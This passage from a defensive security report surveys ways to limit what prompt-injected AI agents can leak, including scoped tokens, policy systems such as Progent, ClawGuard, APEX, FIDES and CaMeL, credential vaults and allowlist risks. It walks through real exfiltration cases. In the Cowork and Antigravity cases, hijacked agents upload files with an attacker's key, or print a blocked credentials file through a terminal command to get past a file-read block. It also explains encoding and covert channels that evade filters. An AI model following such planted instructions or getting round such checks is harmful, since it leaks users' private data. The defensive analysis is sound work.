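Internal services can also require authentication instead of trusting any request that comes from inside the network, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian advise for administration services. If each agent has its own identity, a service can refuse requests that that agent has no reason to make. In the Vertex AI case, the agent ran under a default Google-managed account with broad permissions, and Google recommended replacing it with a dedicated account whose permissions the customer sets.

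The agent's account should also have no more access than the people who can use the agent, as AWS advises for AgentCore. BeyondTrust found that a single AWS permission was enough to read the credentials of any AgentCore role without involving the model, so training the model to refuse would not have prevented this.

Giving an agent a separate identity makes misuse easier to trace, but Sonrai Security notes that AWS's logs attribute actions taken with stolen credentials to that identity, so they can be hard to distinguish from the agent's normal work. An operator who knows where the agent runs can look for uses of its credentials from anywhere else.

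## Permissions for tools and APIs

An assistant that works on GitHub has to contact GitHub's API, so its gateway must allow that host. The same host serves every private repository the assistant's user can open, and it publishes comments that anyone can read. A hijacked assistant can therefore steal private code through that host alone, unless something limits what it may do there.

### An assistant that sorts issues

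Suppose a developer runs an assistant that reads new issues in a public repository, labels them and answers simple questions. It signs in to GitHub with an access token, which works like a password, and the developer has given it one that covers all of their repositories, public and private.

An attacker opens an issue containing instructions for the assistant. The assistant follows them, reads a file in a private repository and posts its contents as a comment on the issue. GitHub accepts both requests because the assistant's token permits them, and the attacker reads the comment.

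If the token covers only the public repository, GitHub won't return the private file. The attacker can hijack the assistant just as easily, but the assistant has no private code to post.

The GitHub MCP case described earlier worked the same way, with a pull request in place of the comment. Each step used access that the user had granted, so a narrower token would have blocked access to the private data without any change to the server. But a developer who also wants help with private code then needs a second token and a separate session, because an assistant that holds both tokens has the broad access again.

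A gateway that decrypts traffic can enforce a similar limit by checking the repository name in each web address. That doesn't work for GitHub's GraphQL API, where every request goes to the same address and has the repository name in its body. Setting the limit in the token is more reliable because GitHub can always identify which repository a request concerns.

Even with the narrow token, a hijacked assistant can post insults or close valid issues in the public repository. The token also can't protect private data that the assistant gets from elsewhere. If the assistant can read the developer's mail, it can post it on the issue. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that, in general, an authorization check covers only the moment of access, and an agent can misuse the data afterwards.

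### Five ways to narrow access

| What the developer limits | Setting for the issue-sorting assistant | What a hijacked assistant loses |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Only tools for issues | Sending mail, opening pull requests |
| Operations | Read code, but never change it | Planting malicious code |
| Resources | One public repository | Private repositories |
| Argument values | Labels from a fixed list | Free text in which to hide data |
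| Duration | Access ends with the run | Later use of a stolen token |

An access token can't enforce every restriction a developer might want. For example, GitHub's permission to write to issues covers comments as well as labels, so a developer who wants an LLM application to set only labels has to build a tool that offers nothing else. A comment can contain a whole file, while a choice of one label from a list of eight carries only log2(8) = 3 bits.

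A time limit does little against a hijacked assistant that acts immediately, but it makes a stolen token less useful. The strictest limit allows each token to be used only once. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) describes a design that checks each proposed action and then issues a single-use cryptographic pass.

An agent that sorts issues does the same job every day, so its developer can set its permissions once. A general assistant might book a flight and later pay an invoice, and any fixed set of permissions that covers both tasks is too broad for either. Several research systems set permissions separately for each task.

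### Permissions on resources

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system in which the user grants an agent access to particular resources. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. The resources form a tree, so permission for a year covers its months and days.

Each application supplies two functions. The first translates a call into the permissions it needs. The second subtracts the permissions the user has granted, and AC4A allows the call only if none remain. For example, a request for events from June 20 to July 10 might need permission for both June and July. If the user has granted only June, AC4A blocks the call and shows the user that July is missing.

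The same permissions apply when the agent uses a web page instead of an API. AC4A hides the parts of the page that the agent may not see or click. But any part that no rule covers stays visible, which is the reverse of default deny. If a website changes its layout, an outdated rule may stop hiding private information.

AC4A also can't check whether the translation function is correct. Sharma and Grossman's example function for a calendar classifies each call by looking for words such as "create" or "update" in its name. It doesn't look for "delete", so it would classify an operation called delete_events with the same arguments as reading.

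Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a simple game and on a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. AC4A blocked the requests that lacked permission, including one for July's calendar when the user had granted access only to June's. They didn't measure how often attacks succeed or how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

Permissions in AC4A last until the user removes them. An agent with permission to change one event could later delete a different event on the same date.

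### Rules written from the user's request

Granting every permission by hand takes effort, so other systems have a language model write the rules. In Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), each rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. A rule might allow Slack messages only to the user "alice". Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else.

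Some requests don't contain enough information to determine every permission the agent will need. In Shi and colleagues' example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The first rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The agent then finds that the list includes sending a summary of recent mail over Slack, so the model proposes new rules that let the agent read mail and send Slack messages.

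Progent then uses a solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, to check whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones blocked. If they do, the user must approve the change. Otherwise, it takes effect at once. In the example, one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if this instruction leads the model to propose a rule that allows the forwarding, the solver detects the added permission and the user can refuse it.

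This protection is weaker once the user has approved broad permissions. In the example, the approved rules allow Slack messages to anyone until the agent has looked up the user's name and the model has restricted the recipient to "alice". If an attacker's text arrived before then, the model might restrict the recipient to the attacker instead. Progent would apply that change automatically, because the change only removes permissions.

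In *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model writes all the rules for a task before the agent calls any tool. The rules list permitted and forbidden network destinations, file paths and commands, and the user can correct them before they take effect. A call that matches neither list waits for the user's approval. The operator can add permanent prohibitions, such as a ban on reading stored login keys, which the rules for a task can't override.

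If a user asks an agent to summarise some blog posts and save the result, the rules might allow access to one website and one folder and forbid shell commands. If a post tells the agent to send the user's login key to an attacker, ClawGuard can block the call both because it runs a forbidden command and because it reads a forbidden file.

A call can satisfy such rules and still contain the wrong value. When a user asks an assistant to pay a supplier, a rule might allow the payment without specifying the account number, because the assistant hasn't looked it up yet. *APEX* (2026) addresses this with a contract that also specifies where each value must come from. A model writes the contract from the user's request, and it doesn't change after that.

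For the payment, the contract might require the account number listed for that supplier in the user's records. Before the payment goes out, APEX works out the number again from its log of earlier tool calls and refuses any other number. If several values fit the description, a model chooses among them, so the check isn't fully mechanical. Some other systems label data and track what it has influenced.

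APEX also plants decoys by replacing some values with unique markers in parts of the untrusted text that the task doesn't need. If a marker appears in a proposed action, the agent has used information that the user's request gave it no reason to use, so APEX blocks the action.

### What the tests measured

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office work. It plants an attacker's instructions in the emails, documents and web pages that the agent's tools return, and checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. *APEX* used 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks from this benchmark. Some attacks try to trigger payments or other unwanted actions, so the scores cover more than data theft.

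Two other benchmarks test attacks made through the tools themselves. Agent Security Bench (ASB) adds the attacker's tools to the agent's tool list, and MCPTox hides instructions in the descriptions of MCP tools.

| System | Tested by | Benchmark | Attack success, without and with the system | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo | 39.9%, 1.0% | About the same |
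| Progent | Shi and colleagues | ASB | 70.3%, 3.9% | About the same |
| Progent | *APEX* | AgentDojo | 17.0%, 0.6% | 88.7%, 87.6% |
| Progent | *APEX* | ASB | 59.8%, 14.3% | 88.2%, 52.9% |
| ClawGuard | Zhao and colleagues | AgentDojo | 0–3.1% depending on the model, 0% | Measured on other benchmarks |
| ClawGuard | Zhao and colleagues | MCPTox, average of five models | 37.9%, 10.5% | Measured on other benchmarks |
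| APEX | *APEX* | AgentDojo | 17.0%, 0% | 88.7%, 86.6% |
| APEX | *APEX* | ASB | 59.8%, 0% | 88.2%, 90.2% |
| APEX | *APEX* | MCPTox | 36.2%, 0% | 69.2%, 66.7% |

Without defenses, attack success rates on AgentDojo range from zero to 39.9%, largely because the agents used different models. Shi and colleagues used gpt-4o, while Zhao and colleagues rebuilt the attacks for OpenClaw and ran them on five newer models, which resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. ClawGuard's perfect score on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that its rules work. Its MCPTox result is more informative because attacks on undefended agents succeeded much more often there.

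Zhao and colleagues used separate benchmarks of web, operating-system and coding tasks to measure how much ClawGuard reduced agents' performance on ordinary work. When ClawGuard refused every call that needed approval, the agents kept 87.4% of their original performance. They kept 95.1% when the user could approve up to three calls per task. Performance fell most on web tasks, to 78.5% of the original without approvals, because these tasks involve more varied sites.

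Two tests of Progent on ASB gave conflicting results. Shi and colleagues found that it had little effect on ordinary work, but in the later *APEX* test, the agent completed 27 of 51 tasks with Progent and 45 without it. One probable reason is that Shi and colleagues approved every new permission automatically, while the *APEX* test counted requests for approval as refusals. More refusals should also have stopped more attacks, but attacks succeeded more often in the *APEX* test, possibly because the two tests used different models to write the rules.

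Progent's rules apply only to tool calls, so they would not have stopped the attacks in which the user's browser loaded an image from the agent's answer. Shi and colleagues state that attacks on text output are outside their system's scope.

### When a model writes a bad policy

The main objection to these systems is that a language model writes the policy and may get it wrong. Writing the policy before the agent reads untrusted text keeps an attacker from influencing it, but the model can still misjudge what the task requires.

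On AgentDojo, such mistakes were uncommon. Progent's initial rules alone reduced attack success from 39.9% to 2.5%. With rule updates enabled, the rate stayed below 5% for every model Shi and colleagues tried for writing the rules. On ASB, most of the attacks that still succeeded used a tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one. Shi and colleagues think a person would struggle to tell such tools apart without knowing which to trust. Rules they wrote by hand stopped every ASB attack.

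Rule updates are riskier because the model writes them after reading untrusted text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may cause Progent to loosen its own rules. This criticism seems to concern an earlier version, since the solver now detects any loosening, but someone still has to reject the change. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo added permissions, so a user would see few requests. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every added permission, but that test assumed the reviewer would notice a malicious recipient, which busy users may not do.

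A weak model makes the problem worse. Zhao and colleagues also tested ClawGuard on malicious or suspicious skills from a public directory. With the weakest model, ClawGuard raised the share of data theft attempts that failed from 41% to 67%, so a third still succeeded. Zhao and colleagues attribute such failures to the model, which also writes ClawGuard's rules and inspects the skills. The model sometimes mistook malicious behaviour for part of the task.

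Poor rules can also block legitimate work. Without approvals, ClawGuard reduced performance on ordinary tasks by 8.1% for GPT-5.4 and 21.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2. APEX stopped all the AgentDojo attacks with each of three models writing its contracts, but the agent completed between 71.5% and 82.9% of users' tasks during those attacks, depending on which model wrote the contracts.

Fixed rules for all tasks would avoid these misjudgements, but they are less precise. *APEX* reports a test of ClawGuard with its released rules file, apparently without task-specific rules. On part of MCPTox, 15.6% of attacks succeeded against ClawGuard and 31.9% against an undefended agent. Attacks designed to evade defences succeeded 39.6% of the time against ClawGuard and never against APEX.

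For some requests, no one can write a good policy in advance. APEX can't fully express an instruction to carry out the to-do list in an email, because the email's author decides what the agent should do. Shi and colleagues use the same example. Even a correct policy may permit harm. If the user asks for a reply based on an email thread, an attacker who wrote part of the thread can influence the reply.

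A bad policy written by a model does less damage when the model can only narrow access that a person has already limited. Progent and ClawGuard both support fixed rules that take priority over the model's. The access token sets another limit, outside the agent. If the token covers only one public repository, no rule the model writes can give the agent access to a private one.

### Keeping credentials out of the model's context

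As with the stolen cloud credentials, limits on an agent's tools don't help once an attacker has its API key. A model that has seen the key can leak it through any of the routes described earlier. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, add that a key pasted into a chat may also end up in logs, stored memories, generated code and error messages, so it can leak long after the conversation ends.

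A credential vault avoids this by keeping the key in a separate program. The agent names the connection to use and makes a request without a key. The vault adds the key outside the agent's view, and only if the request is going to the host the operator configured for that key.

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested a vault made by their own company, Corvic AI, and it passed all 16 security checks. From inside the agent's sandbox, they searched for keys in the program's settings and in 12 common file locations. They also contacted services that send back whatever they receive, to see whether the vault had attached a key to the wrong request. They found no keys. A request to GitHub succeeded although the program that sent it had no credential, while a request to OpenAI's API failed for lack of one. The cloud metadata addresses didn't respond.

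Sixteen checks are too few to rule out rare failures, and one of the two connections in the study didn't work. The vault was set to put the key in a header, but the provider expected it in the URL, so the request failed, though without exposing the key. The file search took place only during this failed run, so no successful request confirms that the vault had a working key to hide at the time. Kenney and colleagues also didn't test redirects, which might carry a key to another host.

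Keys in the material an agent reads need separate protection. Kenney and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, which counted nearly 24 million hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits from 2024, so a coding agent may well come across some. ClawGuard replaces recognisable keys in tool results with a placeholder before the model reads them, but a key in an unfamiliar format could still reach the model.

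Storing a key in a vault doesn't reduce what the key can do. Kenney and colleagues judge that a vault lowers the risk score of an over-privileged connection only from 20 to 15 out of 25. The issue-sorting assistant could still publish private code if a vault held its broad token, because the vault would add the token to the attacker's requests as well as the developer's.

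## Leaks through services that are allowed

Narrow permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do with its user's credentials, but an attacker can also supply their own. Many online services use the same host for every customer, so a gateway that checks only host names allows uploads to the attacker's account as well as the user's.

Before adding a host to an allowlist, an operator should check whether an outsider can read anything that a request to the host can store or trigger, even if it trusts the company that runs the host. A request can store a file, a comment or an answer on a form. It can also trigger a log entry, an email or another request, such as the one Microsoft's preview service sent to the attacker in EchoLeak.

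### Claude Cowork and the attacker's key

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. It reads and edits files in a folder the user chooses, and it runs code in a virtual machine that can connect only to listed hosts. The list included api.anthropic.com because the product needs Anthropic's API to work.

That API also stores files, and it puts each upload in the account whose API key came with the request. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* showed in October 2025, before Cowork existed, how an attacker could use this against Claude's chat application. The application's default network setting, "Package managers only", also allowed api.anthropic.com, the first host on its list. Text that Rehberger planted in a document made Claude save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it with Rehberger's key. Each upload could contain up to 30 MB. Sending that much through name lookups,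 at BeyondTrust's 45 bytes each, would take more than 660,000 lookups.

Claude often refused because it treated a plain API key in a document as suspicious. Rehberger got past these refusals by surrounding the malicious code with harmless code.

Rehberger reported the problem on October 25. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its programme, then said on October 30 that closing it had been a mistake. But data could still leak this way when Cowork launched in January 2026.

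Two days after the launch, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the attack on a folder of confidential property documents. The user added a Word file disguised as a skill, which contained instructions in tiny white text. When the user asked Cowork to analyse the folder with this skill, Claude sent the largest file it could find to Anthropic's API using the attacker's key. Cowork never asked for approval. The attacker could then chat with Claude about the stolen file, which contained financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

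That test used Haiku, a small model. In another test, the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 read a malicious integration guide and uploaded customer records the same way.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes the completed fix. A proxy inside the virtual machine now intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and accepts only requests with the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch outside pages, because the agent could otherwise leak data by putting it in the pages' addresses.

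Anthropic concludes that an allowlist entry is a "capability grant" because it permits everything a program can do at that host. The fix covers only traffic from the virtual machine to Anthropic's API. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that Cowork's web search and web fetch tools bypass Cowork's network controls entirely.

### Google Antigravity and the public request log

Google's coding tool Antigravity, which also leaked data through images, has an agent that can run commands and pass browsing tasks to a second agent. In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (November 2025), researchers posed as a developer who wanted to add an Oracle payments feature and gave Antigravity a guide found online. The guide contained instructions in a one-point font to collect credentials and code and send them to a supposed helper tool.

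Antigravity's default settings barred the agent from reading the file that contained the credentials. When its file-reading tool blocked access, the agent printed the file with a terminal command. It then put the data in a webhook.site URL and had the browsing agent open it.

Webhook.site gives anyone an address and shows them every request sent to it. Developers use it to test whether their programs send messages correctly, which is presumably why Google put it on Antigravity's default list of permitted sites. The browser's check allowed the request because the site was on the list.

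Google warned users about data exfiltration when they first opened Antigravity. PromptArmor took the warning as a sign that Google already knew of the problem and published without reporting it privately. Google answered a separate injection report with "Intended Behavior" and cited its public list of known issues, according to the AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025).

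Removing webhook.site from the allowlist would have closed only one route. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* shows that another of Antigravity's tools could send the same kind of credentials file to an attacker's server without asking the user. Rehberger had reported this flaw in May 2025 to the makers of Windsurf, the editor whose code Google licensed for Antigravity. About two months after Antigravity's launch, CovertSwarm's testers got the agent to run a terminal command that sent credentials to their server, as described in *When Your IDE Becomes An Insider*.

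It is unclear whether webhook.site is still on the default list. Agentpedia's *Antigravity Security Guide*, an unofficial guide updated in March 2026, says that it was and that Google had decided not to fix the leak, but this is a second-hand account of another company's research. Users can check, because the list is a text file on their own machine. According to Google's *Allowlist / Denylist*, Google also keeps a central list of forbidden sites that overrides the local one, so the company could block webhook.site for all users.

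Google's *Environments in managed agents* explains that developers can set network rules when they create a sandbox for the Google-hosted version of the agent. Those rules don't fix the desktop tool, where Odson and Morris's image attack still worked in June 2026.

### Which entries are most dangerous

Many companies permit the main JavaScript package registry (npm), GitHub, Google Docs, and every address under Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud domains. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) explains how an attacker could receive data through each. It advises operators to check whether a service's customers can monitor requests to their own addresses on it, whether an attacker's API key would work there, and whether the agent could submit content to a place the attacker controls.

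The risk is greatest where a hijacked agent can leak data just by opening a URL. Other services require a write request and often an account key, which gives the gateway more to check and the model more signs of an attack to detect.

| Entry | How an outsider can read the data | Risk | Narrower alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request-logging services | Whoever created an address sees every request to it | Highest | None; remove the entry |
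| Wildcards for cloud storage and hosting | Any customer can register a matching name and log requests to it | Highest | The exact name of the organisation's own storage or machine |
| Online forms | Opening an address can submit answers to the attacker's form | Highest | A block on the form pages |
| Analytics, error reporting and APIs that store files | A key in the request determines whose account receives the data | High | The organisation's own key only |
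| Code hosts | Anyone can read public repositories, snippets and comments | High | Read access to named repositories |
| Shared workspaces | Outside guests, public links, or the attacker's own workspace on the same host | Depends on sharing settings | The organisation's workspace, without outside sharing |
| Package registries | Anyone can publish a package and download it | Medium | Downloads only |

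Attackers can easily get a name under a large cloud provider's domain. In a Zenity Labs demonstration that Willison describes, a malicious support ticket contained instructions for the coding agent Cursor to send a secret to a server under azurewebsites.net, a Microsoft domain where customers host their own applications. A wildcard allowlist entry for that domain would have allowed the request.

Analytics services are easy to overlook because they often run in the background. Pluto Security decoded a token that lists the permitted hosts for a sandbox in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting agents. Besides the GitHub and Anthropic APIs, the list included sentry.io, which collects error reports, and statsig.com, which collects usage data. Both serve many customers, so an attacker could open an account with either and try to send stolen data there. The list doesn't show whether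 Anthropic's gateway also checks which account a request uses.

PromptArmor warns that a hijacked agent could publish private data in an npm package. Publishing requires a write request and an account token, so a gateway that permits only downloads prevents it. PyPI, the main Python registry, uses different hosts for uploads and downloads, so an operator can leave the upload host off the allowlist.

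Downloads can still leak a little data. npm publishes download counts for each package, so an attacker who owned many obscure packages could in principle work out which ones an agent had fetched. Other people's automated downloads would add noise, and the attacker would have to wait for the counts to update.

Registries can also let an attacker's code in. Willison (2026) gives the example of a project whose setup instructions tell the agent to run a package called fetch-model-files, which steals data. Once running, the package can search for secrets and encode them without further help from the model. The sandbox's network rules still apply to the package, so to send them out it needs another permitted host that the attacker can read.

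GitHub's main site and raw.githubusercontent.com carry different risks, though PromptArmor groups them together. The main site accepts comments and uploads. raw.githubusercontent.com only serves files, so an attacker can use it to deliver instructions to an agent but can't have the agent post anything there.

### Tying requests to the right account

Anthropic's fix for Cowork checks the API key instead of the data. An attacker can disguise a stolen file in many ways, but the API has to recognise the attacker's key to store the file in the attacker's account. A proxy that decrypts the request can therefore recognise the key too.

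Anthropic placed this check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. But an agent that took full control of the virtual machine might avoid the proxy. The outer allowlist would then let the request through, because it has to permit api.anthropic.com.

The gateway can also supply the credential, as a vault does. Anthropic documents that when Claude Code runs on the web, its sandbox holds only a limited credential, which a proxy exchanges for the user's GitHub token. To stop an attacker from switching accounts, the gateway has to replace or reject any credential already in the request. If it only adds a missing one, the attacker's key passes through. Some services also accept keys in the URL or body, so checking a single header may not be enough.

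Controlling which account sends the data doesn't always control who can read it. Restricting accounts works for Anthropic's API, because an upload goes into the sender's own account. On GitHub, however, users can comment on a stranger's repository from their own accounts. Many Google forms accept answers without an account, so restricting Google traffic to the company's accounts would not have protected Superhuman's users.

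### Restricting paths and visible writes

On services where one customer can write to another's space, the operator can limit the agent to particular paths and methods. For example, the operator might let the agent download packages and read the company's repositories, but not publish packages or create public snippets. The operator has to know what each permitted request does, since even a GET request can submit a Google form. A new feature can also make an approved path unsafe.

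A more general rule is to treat every write that outsiders can see as egress, even when it goes to a familiar service. A comment on a public issue then needs the same approval as an email to a stranger. Claude Code on the web lets the agent push only to its current branch, which protects other branches from changes. But if the repository is public, anyone can read what the agent pushes.

The gateway often can't determine who will be able to read what an agent writes. A company's chat channel may include guests from another company, and a private document may become public months after the agent adds to it. To enforce the rule strictly, an operator has to forbid writes wherever outside sharing is possible, which rules out much of the work people want agents to do.

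Human approval allows more of that work, but it depends on the user's attention. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often users would approve malicious ones.

An approval request also has to describe the real action. In Odson and Morris's attack, Antigravity displayed a request to approve a "visual debug token" without showing the command or the destination. A gateway could generate a more reliable request from the traffic that lists the host, the receiving account and the exact content.

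### Inspecting what the agent sends

Companies have long used data loss prevention software to search outgoing traffic for patterns such as card numbers and passwords. This can catch accidental leaks and careless attackers in traffic to permitted hosts, but it is much less useful against an agent that can transform the data before sending it.

A filter can decode common formats such as ROT13 or Base64 and search the result. But an agent that runs code can encrypt the data with the attacker's public key, which can't decrypt it. The encrypted data looks random, and blocking everything that looks random would also block many ordinary uploads, such as compressed files and images.

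Models will encode stolen data if the request seems routine. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Anthropic reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The encoding would have hidden the credentials from a content filter that searched only for their usual form, though the exercise didn't test one.

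An agent can also send a secret in pieces, as in the *Silent Egress* experiment. The gateway could store earlier requests and try to join the pieces, but it wouldn't have their correct order, and the agent could spread the pieces over several permitted hosts.

Even a filter that interpreted every message correctly would let some data out. Suppose the agent can post only comments from a list of 1,000 harmless sentences. The attacker can assign a meaning to each sentence, just as with a list of web addresses, so 24 comments can send the 40-character key from the earlier example without containing any part of it. To remove this channel completely, the filter would have to leave the agent no choice about what to post or when.

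Ordinary logs may not reveal the theft either, because they show only a successful, authorised API call. If an agent has to use a host that outsiders can read, the operator can reduce the value of what the agent might leak. Willison recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to test accounts with strict spending limits.

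## Narrowing access after the agent has read private or untrusted data

Suppose an assistant researches a supplier on the web and then checks the company's own contracts. A web page might hijack it while it is browsing, but at that stage it has no confidential data to leak. Once it has opened the contracts, any outgoing request might leak them. A fixed allowlist must either block most of the web during the research or let a hijacked agent send the contracts almost anywhere. Instead, the agent's permissions can depend on what it has already read.

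### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the simplest form of this idea. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, the rule allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three needs supervision, such as human approval of its actions.

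This is close to Willison's lethal trifecta, but the third property includes changing state, so it also covers a hijacked assistant that deletes mail. In Meta's example, a developer could make an email assistant safer by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, denying it access to anything sensitive, or requiring a person to check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient.

An agent can also change configuration during a session, for example by starting with internet access and losing the ability to communicate externally when it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because web text stays in the agent's context and may contain instructions. To browse again, the agent needs a new session with an empty context.

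Meta warns that users may approve a risky action without checking it. The rule also treats all private data alike, so an agent that has read a sales forecast and a medical record might use the same list of trusted recipients for both.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control is an older technique from computer security that tracks each piece of data separately. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents. Each piece gets a secrecy label, which lists the people who may read it, and a trust label. When an agent combines two pieces, only people allowed to read both may read the result, and the result is trusted only if both pieces were.

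For example, Alice's agent has access to the lowest price her company will accept. Alice and her manager, Dana, may read this figure, and it comes from a trusted source. The agent then reads an email from Sam, a customer, who copied Dana. All three may read the email, but it is untrusted. Anything the agent writes afterwards may draw on both, so its readers are

{Alice, Dana} ∩ {Alice, Dana, Sam} = {Alice, Dana}

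and it is untrusted.

Before the agent sends a message, ordinary software compares these labels with a policy. The policy in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows a message if every recipient may read its contents, or if the agent decided to send it before untrusted text could influence the decision. If hidden text in Sam's email tells the agent to send him the price, both conditions fail and the software blocks the call. A message to Dana passes because she may read everything in it.

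If Alice had asked the agent to send Sam the price before it read his email, that call would have passed too, since the decision came from Alice alone. A fixed allowlist can't express a rule that lets the agent send Sam the price before reading his email but not after.

Under this policy, Sam's text could still hijack the agent and make it send Dana a misleading message. A stricter policy that requires both conditions would block that message, but it would also block any honest message the agent wrote to Dana after reading Sam's email.

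### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's context influenced a particular output, so the safe assumption is that every output carries the labels of everything the model has read. Under that assumption, a single untrusted email restricts the agent for the rest of the session. When Costa and colleagues added label checks to an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

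Developers can avoid much of this by separating the model that decides which tools to call from text an attacker may have written. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to restrict what such text can influence.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Pick a wrong action, if the attacker's text is in the request itself |
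| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Make a document pass as an invoice when the agent is collecting invoices |
| Dual LLM | A planner works without seeing untrusted text, which a second model without tools reads | Plant false values that the planner passes on unseen |
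| Code then execute | The planner writes a complete program, which ordinary software runs | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request from the context once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | Influence the query, but not the reply written afterwards |

All six give up some flexibility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose agent built on current language models is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they restrict what each agent can do.

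### CaMeL

CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), combines the code-then-execute pattern with labels. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains its parts. Suppose a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to be emailed to a colleague. The planner sees only this request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a Python program that fetches the notes, has a second model summarise them, and emails the result.

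The second model reads the notes but can't call tools. A custom interpreter, the software that runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against the security policy. The planner never sees the notes or the summary.

This design guarantees control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data can't add a step to the program. If the notes contain an instruction to forward the user's mail, the program still has no step that does so. The data can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs and supply values for planned steps. If the program takes the recipient's address from the notes, an attacker can put a different address there. The policy has to guard against this, and it can block the program from sending private data to anyone not entitled to read it.

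The plan has to account for everything the task might require, including the format of each tool's output. Tasks that depend on a to-do list in an email are therefore a problem for CaMeL, as they are for APEX.

### FIDES

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. The planner receives trusted results unchanged, but the software replaces each untrusted field with a placeholder. The planner can pass a placeholder to a tool without reading its contents, or use a second model, which has no tools, to answer a question about them. It can also open the placeholder and read the text, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks many of its later actions.

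Suppose the user wants the agent to check recent mail for a meeting request and create the calendar event. The planner uses the second model to look for a request and restricts its answer to yes or no. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the details into another placeholder, which the planner passes to the calendar. The answer comes from untrusted text, but a yes or no can't contain instructions, so the policy can accept it.

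The software between the planner and the tools runs the check just before each call. If the labels are right, the check guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, meaning that the agent never copies secret data directly to a place where an outsider can read it.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office work used for Progent and APEX. With GPT-4o, they obtained these results:

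| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The task figures come from runs without attacks. The attack figures exclude cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks but Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored.

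Averaged over the four kinds of work, FIDES with checks completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. A better planner narrows the gap. With OpenAI's o1 as the planner, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

The zero is less impressive than it looks, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. In one banking task, the agent changed the user's password because a large transaction looked suspicious. It could do this because the amounts were labeled as trusted, even though anyone who sends money to an account chooses the amount. Costa and colleagues also did not test the restricted yes-or-no answers, since few of the benchmark's tasks need them.

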